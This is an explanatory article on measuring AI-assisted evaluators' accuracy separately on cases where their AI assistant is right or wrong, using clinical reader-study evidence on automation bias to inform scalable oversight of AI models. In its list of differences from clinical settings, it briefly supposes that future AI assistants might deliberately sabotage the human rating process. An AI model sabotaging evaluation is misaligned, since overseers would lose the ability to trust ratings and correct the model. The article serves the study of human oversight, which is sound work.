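# Measuring AI-assisted evaluators separately on the cases their assistant gets right and wrong: what clinical studies imply for AI oversight

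## How AI-assisted evaluators resemble clinicians reading with AI

An AI-assisted evaluator is a person who judges a case while seeing an AI system's output. Examples include a radiologist who reads mammograms using a detection program and a rater who uses an AI fact-checker to check a chatbot's answers for an AI company. Medical researchers have studied the radiologist's situation closely and found that clinicians can become more accurate overall with AI help while becoming less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong. Researchers see this only if they split their results by whether the AI was right. Whether they should measure the people who oversee AI systems in the same way depends on how similar that work is to clinicians' work.

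### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians, called readers, interpret cases with and without AI, and the researchers already know the correct answers. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes the usual design in its guidance for companies that sell detection software for radiology. Several readers each judge many cases, and in the "fully crossed" version every reader judges every case. The control is ordinary interpretation without the software.

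The guidance describes a cross-over design for software that clinicians consult while they look at the image. Readers see half the cases unaided in the first session and aided in the second, and the other half in the opposite order. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not answer from memory. Studies of software meant as a second look can instead use a sequential design, where the reader interprets the image alone and then immediately sees the software's marks.

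To score anyone, researchers need a reference standard, also called ground truth in imaging. It may come from a biopsy, a laboratory test, a follow-up examination or a panel of clinicians who are not being tested. The mammography study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for instance, used pathology results to confirm cancer and two years of normal follow-up to rule it out.

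The design has known weaknesses. Readers may interpret cases differently because they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answer, or because the case set often has a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see.

### Human oversight, and why it now uses AI

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. Some clinicians are already overseers by this definition, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for a particular patient, or a senior colleague who audits the decisions of radiologists using the AI.

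The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the case of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably malignant. The endocrinologist risks a needless biopsy by accepting the flag, or a missed cancer and legal liability by overriding it. Toro-Tobon considers it a fragile assumption that busy clinicians can reliably catch such a tool's errors.

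AI developers need human judgment in training, where people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. They also need it in evaluation, where people score the outputs, and in monitoring, where people look for trouble in what the model does. These judgments get harder as the outputs get longer and more specialised. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but a second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few suspect lines that a person could judge quickly.

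Scalable oversight is the older of two names researchers use for the problem of keeping human judgment useful in these conditions, and its meaning has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, a problem that remains even if human time is plentiful.

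Amplified oversight is a newer name for scalable oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer it because "scalable" can also mean stretching oversight over a large number of inputs. According to Shah and colleagues, the goal is for a person's feedback on an AI's output to be as good as if that person understood every reason the AI had for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. One way to get closer to this goal is to show the person an AI's critique or fact-check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on how well they work comes from experiments.

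One experimental design, which Bowman and colleagues call sandwiching, resembles a reader study. The researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model but may not consult the experts, who only judge how well the participants did at the end of the experiment. In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of existing multiple-choice tests, so people assisted by an unreliable AI had to produce answers that someone else could score.

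### The same terms for both jobs

Two experiments show how the roles of clinicians and AI-assisted evaluators correspond. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

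In the other, Jain and colleagues asked people recruited through the online platform Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Some participants worked alone. Others saw material from an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

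| Term | Radiologist with a suggested category | Rater with an AI fact-checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator: the person who judges the case | The radiologist | The Prolific participant |
| Assistant: the AI that helps the evaluator | The supposed AI product that suggests a category | The fact-checker |
| Overseen model: the AI whose output or behaviour the evaluator judges | None, since the case is a patient's image | Gemini, which wrote the sentence |
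| Ground truth: the answer used for scoring | The correct category for that mammogram | The majority label of three raters with special training in fact-checking |
| Unassisted baseline: evaluators' accuracy on the same cases without AI help | Accuracy on the same mammograms with no suggestion on the screen | Accuracy of participants who saw no fact-check |

The overseen model and the assistant can be the same system. When Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist decides whether to believe the thyroid tool, the tool is both the assistant and the model under review.

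The unassisted baseline deserves the most care. Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings made with right suggestions against ratings made with wrong ones. A baseline would require another reading of the same images without suggestions. Jain and colleagues collected a baseline, but in their main comparison of kinds of help, each participant worked in only one of ten conditions. Unlike in a crossed reader study, the assisted and unassisted raters were therefore different people drawn from the same pool.

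Evaluators over-rely on an assistant when they follow it when it is wrong and do worse than they would have done alone. Identifying this requires a baseline of their unaided performance, because a rater who misjudges a sentence that the fact-checker also misjudged may have done so only because the sentence was hard. Evaluators under-rely on an assistant when it has the right answer and they don't use it.

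### Automation bias

Psychologists named this kind of problem automation bias well before chatbots existed. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the term to mean relying on a cue from a machine, such as an alert, instead of searching carefully oneself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act includes staying alert to automation bias.

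Relying on an assistant can lead to two kinds of mistakes. A commission error is following wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the assistant did not point it out. Lyell and colleagues tested for both by giving 120 medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one drug that was dangerous for the patient. In some tasks the software warned of the dangerous drug. In others it gave no warning about that drug and a false alarm about a safe one. In the control tasks it gave no alerts. The students made more errors of both kinds with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

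The fact-checker can cause the same two kinds of error. A rater makes a commission error by marking a true sentence as false because the fact-checker labeled it "inaccurate". A rater makes an omission error when a sentence contains a true claim and a false one, the fact-checker extracts only the true one, and the rater never checks the other. Jain and colleagues warned their raters of this risk, telling them that some claims might be missing from the list.

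Omission errors are harder for the person making them to notice, because there is no advice to question. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe. It suggests that this tendency strengthens as clinicians come to trust the system more. This is a theoretical claim that the framework does not measure, but it fits older research on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

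### The argument for carrying the method over

The case for measuring overseers of AI in the way the clinical findings suggest runs as follows.

1. Headline accuracy, meaning accuracy averaged over all cases, can hide a loss on the cases the assistant gets wrong.
2. In medicine this loss is real, and the AI's wrong output causes it.
3. People who evaluate AI outputs with an AI assistant show the same pattern.
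4. In oversight, researchers can score the assistant as right or wrong on each case.
5. They also know its error rate, and the cost of errors, well enough to compute a break-even point, the error rate at which the help stops paying.

Therefore oversight studies should report accuracy on the assistant-correct and assistant-wrong cases separately, and state the break-even error rate beside them.

Premise 1 is arithmetic and holds in any field. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and both need causal evidence. Assistants tend to fail on hard cases, where people working alone also do badly, as Jain and colleagues found among their unassisted raters. To show that an assistant lowers accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, a study therefore has to compare assisted and unassisted accuracy on those same cases. If oversight experiments settled premise 3 on their own, premise 2 would be unnecessary. The clinical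 evidence matters because there are still few such experiments.

The two parts of the conclusion also rest on different premises. Reporting the two groups separately requires only premise 4, that researchers can sort the cases. The break-even rate also requires premise 5, so an oversight team that has no idea how much harm a missed failure would do could reasonably report the two groups without using the rate.

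Several differences between the clinic and AI oversight put pressure on these premises:

- Pathology can confirm a cancer, but Jain and colleagues expect trustworthy labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and doubt that a good way of getting them exists for moral questions even now.
- A fact-checker can reach the wrong verdict and still turn up evidence that helps the rater, so "right" and "wrong" describe it less completely than they describe a suggested category.
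- The assistant may share the overseen model's blind spots: the fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' experiments was itself a version of Gemini.
- Future assistants might sabotage the rating process on purpose, a possibility Jain and colleagues take seriously and one that clinical reader studies have no reason to test for.
- Researchers can add extra cancers to a reader study, while the failures that matter most in AI oversight may be too rare, or too unfamiliar, for anyone to collect a test set of them.
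- A misread scan harms one patient, whereas a misjudged output that goes into training can teach the model to produce more like it.

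## How overall accuracy can hide losses on the assistant's errors

Overall accuracy is the average of evaluators' accuracy on the cases the assistant gets right and their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. An assistant worth using is right much more often than it is wrong, so the cases it gets wrong have little effect on the average. Evaluators' accuracy on those cases can fall a long way while overall accuracy rises.

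### The arithmetic

Let e be the assistant's error rate, meaning the share of cases on which its output is wrong. Let Uc and Uw be unassisted accuracy on the assistant-correct and assistant-wrong cases, and let Ac and Aw be assisted accuracy on the same two groups. Headline accuracy is then:

- without help: (1 − e)Uc + eUw
- with help: (1 − e)Ac + eAw

The conditional gain, G = Ac − Uc, is the accuracy that help adds when the assistant is right. The conditional loss, L = Uw − Aw, is the accuracy that help takes away when the assistant is wrong. Subtracting the unassisted average from the assisted one gives:

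change in headline accuracy = (1 − e)G − eL

This requires only that assisted and unassisted evaluators face the same mix of cases, and it assumes nothing about psychology. It counts every mistake as equally bad. L is negative if help raised accuracy even where the assistant was wrong.

Suppose that raters judge 1,000 chatbot answers with an assistant that is wrong about 100 of them. These numbers are invented.

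| | Assistant right (900 items) | Assistant wrong (100 items) | All 1,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | 675 correct (75%) | 60 correct (60%) | 735 correct (73.5%) |
| Assisted | 810 correct (90%) | 20 correct (20%) | 830 correct (83.0%) |
| Change | +135 (G = 15 points) | −40 (L = 40 points) | +95 (+9.5 points) |

The identity gives the same gain: 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 40 = 13.5 − 4 = 9.5 points. The 40-point drop in accuracy on the assistant's errors lowers overall accuracy by only 4 points. A company that saw only the rise from 73.5% to 83.0% would not know that its raters now misjudge 80 of the 100 answers the assistant got wrong, compared with 40 if they worked alone.

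The change in overall accuracy also depends on e, the assistant's error rate. If the same raters behaved the same way with an assistant that was wrong 30% of the time, their overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points. The gains and losses cancel when e = G/(G + L), which is about 27% here.

Two kinds of help can also produce the same overall accuracy in opposite ways. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a hypothetical case with an AI that is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions. People start by following half of its recommendations, without being able to tell good ones from bad, and are right 50% of the time. One type of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct recommendations. Accuracy rises to 60% with either explanation, but on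 the cases the AI gets wrong, people given the first are always right and people given the second are always wrong.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, presents preliminary results from an experiment that added predicted outcomes to an AI's recommendations. Participants who saw the predicted outcomes seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations and follow more correct ones. The two effects offset each other, and overall accuracy did not change.

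Losses on the assistant's errors can also occur when its help is clearly worthwhile overall. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without an AI that checked seven legal requirements and cited the case file. Average accuracy per requirement was 5.3 points higher with the AI. When the AI was wrong, assisted students sometimes followed it on requirements that unassisted students had reviewed correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations, partly because the AI was rarely wrong.

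*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Thirty-three measured performance with the AI, but only 13 separated their results by whether the AI's advice was correct.

### What to report

A study needs to report the four conditional accuracies in the table above, plus the number of cases and judgments behind each one. The counts matter because a researcher may compute an average by giving equal weight to every item, every judgment, or every participant.

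In their fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues studied 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations scored 79.3% on sentences where the verdict was right and 64.0% where it was wrong. Weighting those scores by 60.5% and 39.5% gives 73.3%, which matches the published overall figure. The unassisted raters scored 71.3% and 61.5%, which should average 67.4% with the same weights, but the published overall figure is 69.3%. The overall gain from assistance is therefore 4.0 points using the published figures and 5.8 using the weighted averages. Uneven numbers of ratings per sentence may explain some of the difference, and a reader could check this if the paper gave the number of ratings behind each of the four scores.

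### Measures that resemble conditional loss

Researchers measure people's responses to wrong advice in several other ways, which give very different numbers for the same behaviour. To compare these measures on the invented example, we assume that each item has only two possible verdicts, raters answer alone before seeing the assistant's verdict, and they change their answers only to match the assistant's.

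The simplest measure is the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice. In the example it is 90% − 20% = 70 points. It is tempting to read this as the damage done by wrong advice, but it breaks down as follows:

Ac − Aw = (Uc − Uw) + G + L

Here the gap is 15 + 15 + 40 points. The first 15 arise because the assistant's errors fall on items that are also harder for people. The second 15 are the benefit of correct advice, so an assistant that became more helpful on the cases it gets right would widen the gap without harming anyone.

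Agreement with wrong advice is closer to what most people mean by overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to it when that is undesirable. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives nearly the same definition. The raters in the example agree with 80 of the 100 wrong verdicts, but 40 of those agreements would have happened without the assistant, because unassisted raters make the same mistake on 40 items.

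Agreement is also a problematic measure when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses this using an image-classification task with 1,000 categories. Someone who rejects the AI's wrong label and picks another wrong label has relied "appropriately" by the usual definition, but their answer counts as an error under conditional accuracy.

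Other measures track changes of mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The raters in the example initially disagree with the assistant on 225 items where it is right and 60 where it is wrong. They switch to its answer on 135 of the first group and 40 of the second. The switch fraction is therefore 61% (175 of 285), which combines 135 corrections with 40 mistakes.

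Counting only the harmful switches, in which a rater moves from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, separates them. The example has 40 harmful switches, which matches L because nobody moved the other way. L is the net effect, so if 50 raters had abandoned a right answer and 10 had found the right answer despite the wrong verdict, there would be 50 harmful switches but L would still be 40 points.

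Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures based on the same before-and-after design:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person changes to the correct answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the correct answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

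They leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This is a good way to study how people handle disagreement, but it does not show how many correct answers they could have lost. In the example, RSR is 20 out of 60, or 33%, and L is 60% × (1 − 0.33) = 40 points. If raters alone had been right on only 6% of the assistant-wrong items, the same RSR would mean a loss of 4 points. A study that reports RSR should therefore also report initial accuracy on those items.

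Some definitions set a target for how often people should follow the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest thinking of over-reliance as following a larger share of the AI's recommendations than the share that are correct. In the example, raters agree with the assistant on 890 of 1,000 items, or 89%, and it is right on 90%. By this standard they slightly under-rely on it, even though they lost two-thirds of their correct answers on the items it got wrong.

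*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's. If nothing else about an item suggested which answer was better, that decision-maker would side with the assistant in all 285 disagreements, because the assistant is right in 225 of them. The raters sided with it in only 61%, so again they under-rely. The paper also separates the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the accuracy they lose by following it on the wrong cases. The raters in the example lose accuracy in both ways, since they also switched to the assistant's answer more often in disagreements where it was wrong (67%) than in those where it was right (60%).

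| Measure | Calculation in the example | Result | Needs unassisted answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional loss (L) | 60% − 20% | 40 points | Yes |
| Gap between right and wrong advice | 90% − 20% | 70 points | No |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 80 of 100 | 80% | No |
| Switch fraction | 175 of 285 | 61% | Yes |
| Harmful switches | 60 − 20 | 40 answers | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 20 of 60 | 33% | Yes |
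| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 135 of 225 | 60% | Yes |
| Overall agreement with the assistant | 890 of 1,000 | 89%, against assistant accuracy of 90% | No |

Guo and colleagues' definition is better for deciding whether raters should defer more to an assistant this accurate. Only L measures how much the assistant's help worsens their performance on the cases it gets wrong.

### When there is no unassisted arm

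Suppose a study reports only assisted accuracy, 90% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. Unassisted accuracy on the assistant-wrong cases could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The loss L would be 80 points if people alone would have been right on all of those cases, and −20 if they would have been right on none, in which case the help did some good. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also reports only assisted accuracy.

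Researchers can narrow the range if they control the advice, as they did in 12 of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. If they randomly choose which cases receive wrong advice, the two groups of cases are equally hard on average, so Uc and Uw cancel and the gap equals G + L. The gap is then the causal effect of right advice compared with wrong advice, but researchers still can't tell how much of it is benefit and how much is harm.

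A separate control group can provide the missing baseline. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses one to estimate how readily people accept advice in experiments that never recorded an initial answer. For each case, the share of the control group who disagreed with the AI is the most that advice could change. The acceptance rate is the fraction of that share by which disagreement was lower in the group that saw the advice. Applied to the totals in the invented example, this method gives an acceptance rate of 40 out of 60, or 67%, for wrong advice. The subtraction that yields L uses the same two groups.

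The alternative is to ask each person for an answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. This design needs fewer participants because each person acts as their own control, but it may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and many real decisions include no independent first judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. A rater who normally sees the fact-check straight away could therefore lose more accuracy when it is wrong than a before-and-after study suggests.

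### When help adds little on the assistant's errors but does no harm

An assistant may also greatly improve evaluators' accuracy on the cases it gets right and leave their accuracy about the same on the cases it gets wrong. G is then large, L is zero or slightly negative, and overall accuracy rises at any assistant error rate below 100%. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is over-reliance.

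Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) found a gain of 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant gain of 5.3 points where it was wrong. They called this pattern evidence of overreliance. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed raters only search results and quotations. The gain was 8.0 points where the AI's verdict was right and a statistically insignificant 2.5 points where it was wrong, but they concluded that there was no evidence of overreliance and recommended this form of help. Rishub Jain is the corresponding author of both papers.

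The disagreement comes from the definitions. Raees and Papangelis describe how three schools of measurement classify each combination of initial answer, advice and final answer. Consider a person who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. Under what they call the traditional view, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. Under a third approach, based on how far technology dominates the decision, it is "detrimental reliance". Where help does no net harm, many of the remaining errors on cases the assistant gets wrong may be of this kind.

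It seems better to use "over-reliance" only when people do worse than they would have done alone, because this keeps harm separate from a missed benefit. By that definition, a group with no conditional loss has not over-relied on average. Any informative assistant will produce some asymmetry, because correct answers help people more than incorrect ones.

Xu and colleagues' concern is still reasonable. A person who oversees an AI is most useful on the cases the AI gets wrong, and help that doesn't improve their accuracy there leaves the most important errors in place. But this concern calls for reporting Aw itself, because the loss would be zero even if people were right on only 20% of those cases both with and without help.

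An average loss near zero may hide people who were misled if the evidence corrected an equal number of others. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a loss either, especially when the study contains few cases on which the assistant was wrong.

### Adding cases that the assistant gets wrong

L is hard to measure when the assistant is rarely wrong. With a 10% error rate, a random sample of 200 items includes only about 20 that the assistant gets wrong. If one assisted and one unassisted person judge each item, and the judgments are independent, the standard error on the invented 40-point loss is about 14 points. Selecting 100 items the assistant gets wrong and 100 it gets right reduces the standard error to about 6 points.

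The raw change in overall accuracy from such a study can't be used as a forecast. With half the items assistant-wrong, the invented raters would go from 67.5% unassisted to 55% assisted, and the help would look harmful. Researchers instead estimate G and L separately and put them back into the identity with the error rate expected in actual use, which gives 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 40 = +9.5 points, as before. This reweighted estimate is somewhat less precise than one from a random sample, because the study contains fewer of the assistant-correct items that make up most of its weight. Researchers accept this to get a usable estimate of L.

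Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows how large the correction can be. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate. The researchers chose 16 reviews, eight that the classifier judged correctly and eight that it misjudged, with four fake and four genuine reviews in each group. Among participants who received the advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%.

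If their first answers were about equally accurate on both halves, and they rarely abandoned an answer the classifier had confirmed, then G was roughly 13 points and L roughly 16. At the classifier's ordinary error rate of 14%, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 9 points instead of lowering it, though this calculation is rough.

Reweighting is only valid if the assistant-wrong items in the study resemble the ones that evaluators will meet in practice. Drawing them at random from the assistant's real errors achieves this, but choosing items by the assistant's confidence does not. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all their sentences and 60.5% of the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence set therefore has a higher share of errors, but it leaves out the errors that the fact-checker made confidently, which people may respond to differently. Missed problems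 and false alarms may also need separate weights if the study contains them in unusual proportions. For example, adding cancers to a reader study changes the balance between the two without necessarily adding many assistant errors.

Evaluators must also treat each item as they would in ordinary use, and they may not if the assistant's error rate is high. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less reliable automation. Evaluators who notice that half the verdicts are wrong will probably check more carefully or ignore the assistant. Both G and L then shrink, and reweighting cannot restore them because it changes only how much each group of cases counts. The study would probably understate the loss among evaluators who have spent months with an assistant that is nearly always right.

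Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task and did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was, which makes its errors harder to notice but does not hide the obvious ones. Researchers can also start with a run of correct advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, or give a second group of evaluators the same assistant at its real error rate. That second group will see too few errors to estimate L precisely, but enough correct output to estimate G well. If its G is clearly larger than the enriched group's, the extra errors have probably changed how much people trust the assistant.

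## What clinical studies show when the AI is wrong

According to Premise 2, clinicians become less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, and the AI's wrong output is the cause. Several experiments show clinicians doing badly when the AI is wrong, but fewer show how well they would have done on those cases without it.

### How far accuracy falls

The largest figures come from the mammography experiment in which researchers made up the AI's suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, divided their 27 radiologists by experience and reported these percentages of correct ratings:

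| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI suggested the right category, the three groups of radiologists were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the AI suggested the wrong category, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

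Every reading came with a suggestion, so these gaps are not conditional losses. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on only 20% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions when working alone, the suggestions caused no loss. That seems unlikely, but the study design doesn't rule it out.

Another result makes it more likely that the wrong suggestions did some harm. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. If the images were simply hard, radiologists would make errors in various directions, so errors that lean towards the suggested category are evidence that the suggestion influenced them. This evidence is weaker if the researchers happened to suggest the wrong categories that radiologists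 tend to pick anyway.

This experiment's abstract describes 40 mammograms, 12 of them with wrong suggestions, which implies that right and wrong suggestions accompanied different images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review written for sonographers, seems to read too much into the experiment when it reports that accuracy collapsed under wrong advice although the images were identical.

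Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did collect unaided answers. They gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three X-ray examinations each of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. Participants first looked for pathology without the AI's help. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally the AI's answer with its percentage confidence. The AI was a real image classifier that had done well on its test data but poorly on hospital images, and it was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

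| Participants | AI right: before and after | Change | AI wrong: before and after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 49.2% to 62.6% | +13.4 | 62.3% to 57.5% | −4.8 |
| Students | 44.3% to 57.3% | +13.0 | 59.0% to 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% to 65.2% | +14.7 | 68.6% to 64.3% | −4.3 |

Only the gain was statistically significant. The figures for all participants imply a break-even error rate of about 74%, but the true loss may well have been larger. Rainey and colleagues collected the unaided answers one image at a time, and the final answer only after the participant had seen every image in the examination. A fracture may be visible from only some angles, so the extra images probably helped whether the AI was right or wrong, which would inflate the gain and hide part of the loss.

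The loss also changes so much with the averaging method that it is a poor basis for any precise claim. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy across examinations. Pooling all the individual decisions instead gives 58.0% before and 56.5% after, a loss of only 1.5 points. This calculation uses 255 unaided decisions, as the published totals imply, rather than the 225 printed in the table.

Few studies separate their results in this way. Jackson and colleagues found 13 among the 45 they reviewed, and only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings. The review also required at least 30 participants, so it would have excluded an experiment as small as the mammography one. The 13 studies often found worse performance with wrong advice. But clinicians tended to agree with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and experts were less likely than non-experts to follow them.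 Explanations did not reliably protect against wrong advice, and in three of the studies they made clinicians more likely to lose accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### False labels that evidence does not correct

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians discover that an AI is wrong when they can see how their cases turn out. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were false, since both groups responded identically to the drug. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

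| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
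| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from almost half of the patients labeled "less sensitive". At the programmed recovery rates, about 48% of those patients would recover, compared with 65% of the others. The physicians rated the drug's effect on the "less sensitive" patients almost correctly, but overrated its effect on the patients they had treated most.

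Case difficulty cannot explain these differences, because the patients had no features except the label. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a false AI output changes what physicians do and believe. But they do not measure a conditional loss, because no group worked without labels. This matters most in the second experiment, because people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, a pattern Vinas and colleagues had also found in the general public. The labels account for the 20-point difference between the two ratings, but physicians without any AI might also have rated the drug well above zero.

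The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it could be sensible in that situation, but argue that the recoveries should still have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug.

### Resistance to wrong advice

Dermatologists were much harder to mislead in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The 223 dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five of the images.

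When a dermatologist started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 85.6% of the time (487 of 569 cases). The published counts also give accuracy in both groups:

| | AI right (4,237 judgments) | AI wrong (1,115 judgments) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| After the advice | 70.5% | 43.9% |
| Change | +3.1 points | −7.1 points |

The 7.1-point loss is small compared with the gaps in the mammography experiment, but it is more than twice the gain. Overall accuracy rose by one point only because the AI was right on 19 of the 24 images.

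The dermatologists' resistance also had little to do with skill at spotting errors, because they ignored most of the good advice too. They replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one in 10.0% of the cases where they could have, and lost a right answer after wrong advice in 14.4%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counted a slider in the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist could therefore lose a right answer with a small move towards the AI but usually needed a larger move to gain one. Küper and colleagues also used a finer measure, how far the slider moved as a fraction of its distance from the advice, and found slightly more reliance on right advice than on wrong.

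Clinicians who check a first reading may be more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague and still end up with worse results. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammograms first read by an AI with mammograms first read by a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than human first readers did.

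### Hard cases as a rival explanation

An AI tends to fail on cases that people also get wrong without help, such as a faint tumour or a disease with unusual symptoms. This is the main threat to the causal half of premise 2.

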